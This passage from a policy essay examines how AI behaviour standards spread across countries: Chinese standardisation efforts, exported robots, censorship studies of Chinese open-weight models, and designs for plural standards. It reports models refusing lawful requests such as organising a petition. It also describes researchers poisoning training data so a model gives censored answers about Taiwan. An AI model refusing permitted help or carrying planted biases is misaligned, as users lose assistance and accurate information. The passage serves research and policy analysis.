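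The guideline covers the objectives of generative AI systems, the sources of risk, who faces those risks, and how to analyse and control them. A company could follow all of it and still decide for itself what its chatbot says to a suicidal user. But a list of risks can still reflect values. If the published guideline included something other countries would not have written, such as China's "core socialist values", that would be good evidence for the first-mover argument.

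China also led what SESEC calls the first international standard for eldercare robots. The standard covers design, manufacturing, testing and certification, and some of its clauses may well concern behaviour, since these robots work close to frail people. More than 100 Chinese experts are registered in the AI subcommittee, where they lead the working groups on data and on computational approaches, subjects that have little to do with how an AI system behaves towards people.

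Other countries make early proposals too. In April 2026 Singapore announced a proposal for an ISO/IEC standard on testing generative AI, partly through red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Testing requires a definition of a bad answer, so Singapore's text could influence behaviour more than China's guideline does. Any proposal can still fail for lack of support, as China's face recognition draft did, or for lack of users, as China's 3G technology did abroad.

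### Do developing countries adopt ITU standards as policy?

People who worry about Chinese influence often argue that developing countries adopt ITU standards as policy, even though rich countries may ignore them. A 2025 article in Geopolitical Monitor made the related argument that China shapes standards early in bodies like the ITU so that its technologies become locked in worldwide. The article names no country that has adopted an ITU standard in this way.

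The mechanism is plausible, because nearly every state belongs to the ITU and a ministry with few telecom engineers will find a finished text attractive. Some ITU standards are used almost everywhere, such as the numbering plan that gives France the code 33 and Kenya 254. But rich countries use the numbering plan too, because international calls depend on it. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether Kenya would adopt an ITU standard on video surveillance, where it doesn't need to match other countries.

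The British password rule can be traced from a code of practice through a European standard into Australian law. Comparable evidence for surveillance would be a list of laws, licences or public tenders that cite any of the 15 ITU standards that Chinese editors steered to approval. Nobody seems to have published such a list. The claim may still be true in some countries, but the evidence for it is much weaker than its popularity suggests.

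Even a list of citations would be hard to interpret, because a government may cite a standard as a result of choosing a product. A government that has already decided to buy Chinese cameras might copy the supplier's specifications, including references to ITU standards, into its tender.

### Exported robots

China made 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, about 90 per cent of the world total, according to MERICS's *Embodied AI*. Another estimate, which clearly uses a different method, puts Chinese companies' shipments that year at about 17,000. The Australian researcher Marina Zhang (2026) argues that exports of cheap Chinese robots extend China's technical standards into new markets, and points to factories in Southeast Asia, where Chinese robots are already becoming more common.

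A norm can reach another country as a robot's factory setting. If a Vietnamese warehouse buys a robot that slows to 0.5 metres per second near people, as China's new national standard advises, the manager may never learn where that speed came from and will probably leave it unchanged unless it holds up the work. But if a German care home bought a robot that messages a resident's daughter whenever the resident seems sad, the home's lawyers would want that function turned off before the robot was used.

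Importers will probably change the settings they object to, if they can, and keep the rest. This would spread a good deal of Chinese engineering practice but few contested values. No published study appears to have checked which settings importers of humanoid robots change. The closest precedent is WAPI, the Chinese wireless security standard, which foreign phone makers added for China without making it the normal way to connect elsewhere. Zhang similarly expects many robot makers to build "dual-stack" products that can meet two sets of rules, although this costs more.

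Some features would be harder to change, such as the unalterable identity code in China's planned ethics standard. Some importing countries might object to the code. If manufacturers build it into all their robots, those countries could refuse to use the records but could not easily remove the code. The planned reminder that the user is talking to a robot might also spread to other countries if making one version of the speech software is cheaper than making two, though few countries would object to it.

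For now, Chinese humanoid robots have little social behaviour to pass on to other countries. MERICS reports that they work mainly in training centres, research laboratories, logistics and manufacturing, mostly in small trials, and that the robots in promotional videos often follow a script or are remotely operated. A laboratory that buys a robot to program it will replace much of its default behaviour within weeks. The software is also not wholly Chinese, because most major manufacturers use development tools or chips from the American company Nvidia. These probably affect how a robot grasps a cup more than how it addresses its owner.

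International safety requirements for humanoids may also be finished before the robots are common in homes. Zhang notes that an ISO committee, TC 299, is writing these requirements, which could give importing countries a common minimum that did not come from China alone.

### Models that anyone can download

The evidence is much better for language models, because researchers can question the same model in different places and languages. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which means they publish the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. Anyone can then run a copy of the model or retrain it. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from NIST, the American government's standards agency.

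Chinese models answer political questions differently from American ones. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the American models no more than 3 per cent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics.

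Pan and Xu suspect that regulation is an important cause. Of the four Chinese models, the only one tested in a version that predates the 2023 rules on generative AI also had the lowest refusal rate. But that is a single model, from an academic background, and they say their study cannot establish causation.

These questions were all about China, which matters less to most foreign users than their own countries do. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, therefore tested whether the caution extends further. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese and four American models refused these shares of the English requests:

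| | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models' restrictions apply mostly to requests about China. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but referred the organisers of the same petition in China to official channels. Still, the Chinese models would refuse to help someone start a petition in Atlanta about a quarter of the time, while the American models never would. The Chinese models also refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people in support of a government, so they were not simply protecting governments from criticism.

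The effect tends to be weaker in languages other than Chinese. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. NIST has an interest in the results, since its evaluations carry out a government plan to promote American AI, and the Commerce Secretary responded to the DeepSeek results by calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But university researchers have found similar patterns.

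Most commercial users would rarely notice the norms of the country where a model was made. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), eight models from Chinese providers left 18 of 23,736 attempts at financial questions unanswered, or 0.08 per cent. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. These refusals might annoy an analyst who covers Chinese companies, but they would hardly change the analyst's values.

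### Whether the norm is in the weights

Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the refusals came from the models' weights or from filters on the providers' servers. This matters because a filter on a server in Beijing affects only people who use that provider's service, while refusals trained into the weights can affect anyone who runs a copy of the model.

DeepSeek's R1 has both. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how filters in the official app interrupt or overwrite answers on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, showed that downloaded copies of R1 were restricted as well. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 either refused or answered with a stock reply favourable to China, and that three American models did not treat as harmful. They then gave the same prompts to related models:

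| Model | Origin | Refusals and stock replies |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | All, because the researchers chose the prompts that way |
| V3 | DeepSeek's general model, which contributed to R1 | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models | DeepSeek trained them on R1's answers | 0.15–0.30% |
| QwQ-32B | A separate reasoning model from Alibaba | 0.13%, counting refusals only |
| R1-1776 | The American company Perplexity retrained R1 | None |

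The comparison somewhat exaggerates the differences, since any other model would look less restricted on prompts chosen because R1 refused them. But on a fresh set of questions in 96 sensitive categories, R1 gave no proper answer to any question in 66 of the categories.

The low figures for the six smaller models are the most interesting because DeepSeek made these models itself. It passed on R1's skill at mathematics and coding with almost none of the political restrictions, probably because few of the training examples were political. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was similarly open when the researchers ran it themselves but much stricter on Alibaba's website. Chinese companies can evidently publish models abroad that are less restricted than their services at home must be.

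Who hosts a model can also matter. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to R1 and found that its answers differed significantly from those of a mostly Western group of models, but the version on Amazon's cloud did not show this difference. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the restrictions are in the weights. Amazon's version may have used different settings, or the two studies may have measured different things.

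### After retraining

A foreign company that dislikes a model's politics can retrain it. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics to make R1-1776, and Naseh and colleagues found no remaining refusals. Adding restrictions is also easy. When the same researchers mixed 30 censored answers about Taiwan into a training set of 1,000 other examples, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan.

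Retraining does not always remove a norm permanently, however. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) tested a smaller version of R1-1776 and found that it refused ten groups of topics after it was compressed to save memory, but none of them before. Perplexity was using the compressed version in its own service. A company that tests one version and sells another could therefore bring back a norm it had retrained the model to remove.

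A model can also keep its opinions after its refusals are removed. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested "uncensored" versions of two models, which other people had edited to remove refusals. Ko scored their answers from −1 (the Chinese government's position) to +1 (the Taiwanese government's). The edited version of Alibaba's Qwen answered every question about 1989 and scored 0.21 to 0.34 higher than the original, but it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

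The other model came from Nvidia. The original scored +0.58 when Ko wrote in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and +0.05 in the simplified ones used in mainland China. It gave the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic a 6 per cent chance of being true in traditional characters and 91 per cent when the same words were in simplified ones. Ko found that Beijing's terms for Taiwan appear 3.7 times as often on Chinese web pages in simplified characters as on those in traditional characters. Nvidia's training data also included text generated by Chinese models. Either could explain why an American product repeated a Chinese position without any standard requiring it.

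Ko also found a much easier remedy than retraining. Four sentences of standing instructions raised the edited Qwen's score to between +0.93 and +0.97. Ko has an obvious political interest in the subject and tested only four heavily compressed models, but the result suggests that operators can often override a bias if they know about it, and will otherwise pass it on.

### American norms travel too

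Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and made each model choose which country had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China before post-training and favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. The American models from Meta and Google and the French model from Mistral became less favourable to China.

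Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their developer's country. With only seven models this could be chance, and only Qwen ended up clearly in favour of China. But the finding matters for countries that build on foreign models. *Typhoon-S* (2026) reports that Thailand's national model began as a Qwen base model, which its developers trained further on Thai text. If national bias enters mostly in post-training, a country that starts from the base model and does its own post-training may avoid most of it. But Ko's result for Nvidia suggests that some of the bias may come from web text.

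On everyday morality, American influence on AI models seems much stronger than Chinese influence. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models with those of thousands of people in both countries. It used two surveys, one about moral principles such as loyalty and fairness and one about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Prompting a model in Chinese, or telling it that it was Chinese, made only a small difference.

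*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries on a different measure of culture, and found that five of the models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek's models were among those five, and were further from China than any of the others. The most likely reason is the amount of English text in the training data, though some Chinese developers may also have trained on answers from American models.

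Neither American nor Chinese models are uniform in the values they reflect. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and judged how favourable each description was. The results differed between world regions. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models for domestic users differed from those for international users.

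A Chinese model used abroad therefore tends to express the Chinese government's position on a few subjects and something like American views on most others. The Chinese government wrote rules for Chinese models and checked that companies followed them, whereas American attitudes to divorce spread without the US government writing a standard. This supports the idea that moving early brings influence, but the early movers were the people who put so much English text online and the companies that trained models on it.

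### Agreements between governments

China has signed 65 documents on standards cooperation with 48 countries in its Belt and Road programme of overseas investment, according to SESEC. This cooperation has had its best results in trade and construction. Some 44 of these countries recognise a Chinese standard for iron pipe fittings. Indonesia's first high-speed railway follows Chinese standards from the track gauge to the signals, with local adjustments. In Zambia, farmers who used adapted Chinese standards extracted 15 per cent more oil from marigolds.

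These examples show how a standard can arrive with a loan, a contractor or useful advice. But none of the cases SESEC describes involves the behaviour of AI, and Indonesians would have more reason to object on principle to a robot that discussed religion with their children than to a track gauge.

China is now using similar methods for AI. At a forum in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Chinese institutes, the British Standards Institution and the Russian Academy of Sciences began drafting global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence, according to China Daily's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026). SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* describes this as the launch of the guidelines. They will cover human-machine interaction and ethics, but for factories, where people are less likely to turn to AI for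 companionship. British and Russian co-authors should also make it harder for China to include values that only China holds.

A new version of a Chinese suite of AI tests may matter more. The suite covers language models, agents and robots, and its publishers, who include Huawei and Baidu, want other countries to recognise its results. If the tests graded conduct as well as performance, that recognition could spread Chinese views of what makes a good answer without any country adopting a Chinese rule. At the same forum, Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards, made a rival proposal to rate AI systems on about 20 indicators so that buyers can compare them.

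China has also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation headquartered in Shanghai, which it presented in July 2025 as a complement to the work of the United Nations. It could train officials from countries with few specialists and offer them model texts. It might also help China win votes in ISO and IEC, where countries that took no part in drafting a text can still save it from rejection. There is no good evidence yet that countries with Chinese standards agreements vote with China, and their voting records would be a better test of this than the number of agreements.

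### Local law, rival standards and buyers

An importing country can restrict a foreign AI app by law. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The order worked against the app because a regulator can give orders to the app's provider. It did not affect copies of the model's weights on Italian computers. The weights carry the most Chinese political content, and they are also the hardest to restrict by law.

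The European Union relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching parts of the law. A Chinese manufacturer may ignore the standard, but must then prove compliance another way, which usually costs more. It therefore has a strong incentive to follow the standard for products it sells in Europe, and perhaps for those it sells elsewhere. European committees can also adopt ISO and IEC standards, so a clause that China proposed at ISO or IEC could become part of a European standard if the committees kept it.

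The United States prefers to spread its norms through its products and allies. Geopolitical Monitor describes American strategy as binding partner countries to American hardware, software and safety standards. This has a good chance of working for AI agents because American companies moved first. Anthropic published a protocol for connecting models to tools in 2024, Google published one for communication between agents in 2025, and developers in many countries use them. NIST began its own work on agent standards in early 2026. China's agent standards, which appeared in English at the Shanghai forum, come with open-source code that keeps them compatible with existing global protocols. Chinese drafters have thus accepted that they are late, at least on the technical connections, but compatibility still leaves them free to write their own rules on identity.

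Buyers have the most direct control, provided they check what they are buying. A hospital can write its own instructions for a model, a government can retrain one, and a care home can refuse a robot it finds intrusive. But Nvidia checked its model for unwanted bias only in English, and in English the model rejected Beijing's claim to Taiwan almost every time. A school in Singapore, where people write Chinese in simplified characters, could rely on that check and still give its pupils a model that accepts the claim when they ask in Chinese.

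## Standards that allow for more than one set of values

A care home can change how an imported robot behaves only if the manufacturer has made that behaviour adjustable. A plural standard, meaning a single standard that allows for more than one set of values, could require manufacturers to do this. In the coordination game, this would reduce *v*, the loss from living under another country's norm, while keeping some of *c*, the gain from having a common one.

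### Four designs

Drafters can leave this room in at least four ways, which differ mainly in who gets to choose.

A common minimum contains requirements that apply everywhere, and countries, companies or buyers may add to them. Singapore, for example, copied ETSI's password rule and added another of its own.

A process standard, such as IEEE 7000, sets out how an organisation must reach a decision but not what it must decide.

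A standard can list several acceptable profiles of behaviour and require each product to declare which one it follows. Food labels work roughly like this. Halal, kosher and vegan shoppers can use the same supermarket because each label has a published meaning.

The last design lets users adjust a system's behaviour within limits. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) cites one such proposal, "personalisation within bounds", in which people tune a model to their liking as long as they do not break their community's rules.

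Real documents often mix these designs. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes background values and explicit rules, and a process for changing them. Users can switch off some default behaviours.

### One clause in four forms

Suppose a committee has to decide when a care robot may override a patient's refusal of medicine by forcing the patient to take it or hiding it in food. Asking again or telling a nurse does not count as overriding, though some patients would object to either of these too.

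| Design | The clause | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common minimum | A robot must not override a refusal by an adult who is able to make the decision. | Competent adults can refuse everywhere | Patients with dementia, children, and how often the robot may ask again |
| Process standard | Before using the robot, the operator must consult patients, relatives and nurses, record when it may override a refusal, and name the person responsible. | Who takes part, and who answers for the result | Whether the robot may override anybody |
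| Declared profiles | The operator must choose one profile and tell patients which it is. (A) Never override. (B) Override only if a doctor finds the patient unable to decide and a missed dose could kill. (C) Override whenever the doctor in charge orders it. | Which policies are acceptable, and that patients know which one applies | Which profile the operator chooses |
| User-adjustable | Patients may tell the robot in advance to override a later refusal if they become unable to decide. Otherwise it must not override. No instruction may permit physical force. | The default and the outer limit | What each patient chooses |

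Suppose an 82-year-old woman with dementia refuses her heart tablets. The common minimum may not protect her, because she may be unable to make the decision. Under the process standard, the robot does whatever the care home wrote down. With declared profiles, the robot leaves her alone under A, acts under B only if a doctor has found her unable to decide and missing the tablets could kill her, and follows the doctor's orders under C. Under the adjustable clause, her treatment depends on what she chose years ago, perhaps before she knew what living with dementia would be like. People disagree about whether that earlier choice should bind her now, so even the design that gives users the most freedom contains a value choice.

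A survey would not necessarily settle what the clause should say. In *Ethics 4.0*, Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023) asked 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, to judge a human or robot nurse whose patient refuses medicine. The nurse either respected the refusal or did not accept it, without using force. Participants found it more acceptable to respect the refusal, but they thought the nurse who did so was warmer, less competent and less trustworthy. A manufacturer that wanted people to approve of its robot might therefore design it differently from one that wanted people to trust it.

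The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson programmed an early robot, a small humanoid, to weigh the two considerations when reminding patients to take their medicine, according to AZoRobotics. If missing a dose carries little risk, as with a painkiller, the robot stops pressing the patient. That seems sensible, but someone still has to decide what counts as little risk.

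### What a tester would have to measure

Pluralistic alignment is the study of how AI can allow for more than one set of values. Most technical work in the field concerns the answers of language models, not the actions of robots. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three aims: presenting a range of reasonable answers, steering to a stated outlook, and matching a population's spread of views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works and set out what evidence each aim requires.

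Presenting a range of answers is called Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A tester compares the model's answer with a list of the views that people actually hold. Coverage is the share of the listed views that appear in the answer, and validity is the share of the answer's views that are on the list. If the list has five views and a model presents four, three of which are on the list, its coverage is 60 per cent and its validity is 75 per cent. The tester needs both figures because a model could achieve full coverage by listing every opinion it could generate.

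Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how many of people's differing views models' answers covered, using 1,208 Americans and 60 questions. Participants wrote down their own views, voted on one another's statements and rated how well eight models' answers represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, and counted a group's view as covered if its members gave the answer an average of at least 4 out of 5. The models covered between 35 and 41 per cent of views on average. If a view counted as covered when any of the eight models represented it, the figure would be only 69 per cent. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

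An answer's score depends on how the tester counts the views it covers. On gun control, the study found six distinct views. An answer that covered only two of them would score 33 per cent if every view counted equally, but 66 per cent if each view were weighted by the number of people who held it, because about two-thirds of participants held one of those two. If a standard required a score of "at least half", the answer would therefore fail or pass depending on whether the drafters cared more about minority views or about the number of people represented.

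Coverage is also different from neutrality. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study's ratings of political slant, using the seven models and 15 questions that both studies included. The models that covered more views tended to be rated as more slanted. Seven models are too few to establish this pattern, but it is plausible because a bland centrist answer can look neutral while leaving out most of what people think.

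Steering a model to a stated outlook requires a different test, which compares the model's answers before and after the instruction with evidence of what the group thinks. Suppose 70 per cent of a group supports a policy and the model, without instructions, supports it 50 per cent of the time. If telling the model to answer as a member of the group raises this to 65 per cent, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5. If the instruction raises it to 95 per cent, the model has responded much more strongly, but the gap has grown to 25 points and the answers are a caricature of the group's views.

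*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared the advice of three leading models with national survey data on values. The models' advice was much more individualist than the local population in Nigeria and India, but less individualist than the population in Japan, probably because the training data contained old stereotypes of a group-minded society. A committee that added a "Japanese" profile to a menu of value profiles would have to check it against what Japanese people say now.

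A model matches a population's spread of views when it gives each answer as often as people do. The usual measure of the gap adds up the differences between the two sets of percentages and halves the total. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people choose three answers 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the time, and a model gives them 70, 30 and 0 per cent of the time. The gap is only 10 points, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. A tester would also have to check for missing answers.

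This aim suits a model that simulates an opinion poll, but it would be absurd for a care robot. If 60 per cent of a population wanted robots to respect refusals, a robot that matched the population would override four in ten refusals at random, which hardly anyone on either side would want. Sorensen and colleagues note that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

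Steering is the most useful of the three for behavioural standards because both declared profiles and user settings depend on it. Presenting a range of answers suits advice and political questions, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train even a single small model to do it. But tests of this ability are still patchy. Wu and Bodhwani found that none of the 29 studies that met their strictest criteria measured coverage for a particular country or subgroup. A committee that wanted to require models to cover the range of Nigerian opinion would probably have to develop a test first.

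### Asking the public

Researchers have also asked the public to help write the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), an early example, trained a model on principles from members of the American public. The model showed less bias than a comparison model on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively instead of refusing to answer.

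In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 sensitive prompts. An OpenAI model ranked the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the results suggested and rejected or postponed others.

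The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how far the world agrees with OpenAI. Every participant had to read English, about a third lived in the United States, and the ranking model had been trained on human preferences. Online recruitment may add further bias. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*, some of the teams it had funded found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more supportive of how models behaved.

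People also disagree more when they answer in their own words. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 short descriptions of how AI should behave, written by people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common value, but only 49 per cent asked for it, and most of the other values each appeared in fewer than a quarter of the descriptions. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, such as citing sources, giving experts' opinions or being willing to state unpopular views. Some wanted strict guardrails and others wanted none. The percentages are approximate because two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately. Someone who leaves a value out of a 40-word answer may also still care about it.

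Many respondents distinguished between what AI should do by default and what it should do on request. Unlike a single rule, a user-adjustable standard can express that distinction.

The largest of these studies, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday prompts and chose between answers that reflected different values. For example, someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss might prefer a reply that affirms their faith or a secular one about how healing takes time. Twenty-one models then answered the same prompts. In English, their answers leaned so consistently towards secular values and self-expression that they matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

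This matters for consultations as well as for models, because participants usually choose from answers that a model has written. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15 per cent of the sets included an answer that reflected traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60 per cent. Participants cannot choose an answer they are not offered, so whoever produces the options has some of the influence of a committee member who writes the first draft.

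### Who writes the common minimum

The first-mover argument may still apply to a plural standard, because somebody has to write the common minimum. The other designs have the same weakness, because somebody has to decide whom to consult, which profiles to list and where to set the limits on users' choices. The best reply is that a common minimum should contain only what every country would accept anyway, which leaves its writer little to decide.

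Suppose three countries have different rules on overriding a refusal of medicine, depending on the risk that a missed dose would kill the patient:

| | Risk up to 5% | Risk of 5–20% | Risk above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Country B | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| Country C | Forbids | Allows | Requires |

All three countries can accept a ban on overriding when the risk is 5 per cent or less. Above that, the common minimum can't include a rule, but each country can add its own. It doesn't matter which country writes this minimum, because any of them would write the same text.

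But a fourth country, Country D, might allow overriding at any risk above 1 per cent. If every country has a veto, the common ban shrinks to risks of 1 per cent or less. If the four countries use the ISO voting rules and all take part, three votes to one are just enough to pass the 5 per cent version over D's objection. The content of the minimum therefore depends on which countries take part and which voting rules they use. It also depends on whoever framed the question in terms of the risk of death, which ignores the humiliation of being held down.

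A committee makes similar choices when it decides which answers are reasonable enough for a model to present. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it, and they allow further restrictions for safety. Committees in Beijing and Taipei would produce very different lists of reasonable answers about Taiwan's status.

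Standards based on public input can still favour some values over others. For *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI collected about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts, then made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to include the Islamic context, and others wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The shorter version includes neither criterion but requires the answer to mention gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

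A minimum standard does not impose its writer's values through clauses that every country would have written anyway. A likely example is the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, which both China and California already impose in some form. The country that writes the minimum can still add a little more than everyone accepts. Even so, it has much less influence than it would through a single detailed standard, because other countries can add their own rules on anything the minimum leaves out.

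### Disagreement within countries

Even if every country accepted the minimum, letting each country choose for itself could leave many of its people living under values they reject. In all five countries that Zhang and colleagues studied, a substantial share of people favoured each of the four combinations of secular or traditional values with self-expression or security, so no single national profile would suit everyone in a country.

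A model can match a country's average opinion and still misrepresent every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a country with two groups of equal size. In one group, 80 per cent prefer option A, and in the other, 20 per cent do. A model that reverses the two groups still gets the national figure of 50 per cent right, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

Grouping people by their values instead of their nationality is of limited help in predicting their views on AI. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories and divided them into 11 groups according to their values and social position. The share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged only from 49 to 62 per cent across the groups, and most of the disagreement was between people in the same group. The survey asked about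 AI in general, so values might predict views on particular behaviours better. Still, it would be unwise to assume that someone who fits a "traditional" profile wants AI to behave in traditional ways.

A natural approach is to let each person choose. In November 2025, 503 people from India and the United States discussed AI agents in a forum supported by Meta and several other companies. They received balanced briefing materials, questioned experts and talked in small groups, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in both countries preferred agents that adapt to a user's culture over standardised ones. They wanted agents to ask users about their preferences rather than infer them from location or language.

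Letting each user choose how a system behaves works well when the behaviour affects only that user and the user is a competent adult, as with how warmly a companion app talks. It works less well when several people share a system. A robot on a hospital ward, for example, cannot follow every patient's preference about how loudly it speaks at night. It also doesn't help people who cannot choose for themselves, such as small children or a patient who developed dementia before leaving any instructions. Somebody else then has to choose, and the patient's children may disagree with one another as much as two countries do.

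Personal choice can also reduce the range of views a person sees. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* finds that models present fewer viewpoints when they have information about the user's beliefs. A standard could let users adjust an assistant's tone and manners while still requiring the assistant to describe opposing views on contested questions.

Some governments would also refuse to leave certain choices to individuals. China's regulators are unlikely to let each user decide whether a chatbot upholds core socialist values, and many countries would not let a 13-year-old turn off a limit on romantic role-play. For clauses on such matters, the realistic alternative may be a rule that varies by country, even though each country's rule will override the values of many people who live there.

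### When a good process leads to a bad result

Process standards avoid much of the argument about values, but an organisation can follow every required step and still make a harmful decision. For example, a care home could consult patients, relatives and nurses, record every meeting and name a responsible manager, then decide that its robots will hide sedatives in the breakfast of anyone who refuses them. The home would still comply with the process clause and could be certified.

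Defenders of process standards can answer that a written decision with a name attached is easier to find and criticise than a setting that nobody remembers choosing. They can also point to a weakness in testing results alone. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how closely language models followed organisations' decision policies. In one field, models that followed the policy to very different degrees produced similarly accurate results. A tester who saw only the results could not have told which models were applying the organisation's values, and the models might behave quite differently in a new situation.

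That is a good argument for examining how a system or organisation reaches its decisions, but not for certifying it on that basis alone. Giving the hidden sedatives would be just as wrong if the records were complete. A process standard needs to be combined with a common minimum, such as the ban on overriding competent adults, that rules out the worst results. This answers most of the objection, although the committee must again argue about what the minimum should contain.

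The process requirements can also be too weak. OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people and published the data, which is more than most companies have done. But it selected the prompts, decided internally which changes to adopt, and did not ask participants whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant. OpenAI itself lists most of these limitations. Its consultation would satisfy a clause that required only "public consultation", and a much more superficial one presumably would too. A stricter clause could require the organisation to show participants the final text and publish its reasons for rejecting their suggestions. The certificate could also state that the auditor checked how the organisation reached its policy but did not judge whether the policy was good.

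## Standards that differ by country

A jurisdiction-specific standard sets requirements that depend on the country where people use the system. Like a plural standard, it allows for different values, but the choice depends on local law rather than on the buyer or the user. OpenAI's higher minimum age for trusted contacts in South Korea is a small example.

Drafters can write such a clause by referring to local law, for instance by requiring a care robot to follow the rules on refusing treatment that apply where it works. That clause never goes out of date, but every manufacturer then has to research nearly 200 countries, many of which have no rule that clearly covers robots. Drafters can instead list each country's requirement in an annex. A laboratory can test a robot against a list, but somebody has to update it whenever a parliament changes the law.

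### What trade law allows

Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires countries to base technical regulations on the relevant international standard if one exists or is about to be completed. This gives those who write standards early some influence over other countries' rules even before a standard is finished. A country may depart from the standard if following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective. The article's examples of reasons to depart are climate, geography and technological problems, which are little help to a country that simply disagrees about how a robot should behave. But the agreement's list of legitimate objectives is open-ended and includes preventing deceptive practices, which would cover a rule that robots must not pass themselves off as human quite well.

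A country that departs from a standard doesn't have to prove it was right to. Peru challenged a European rule that stopped it from selling its fish as "sardines", although an international food standard allowed the name. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, put the burden of proof on Peru, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. Peru met it and won. It would probably be harder to prove that a standard on alerting relatives suits another country's idea of privacy.

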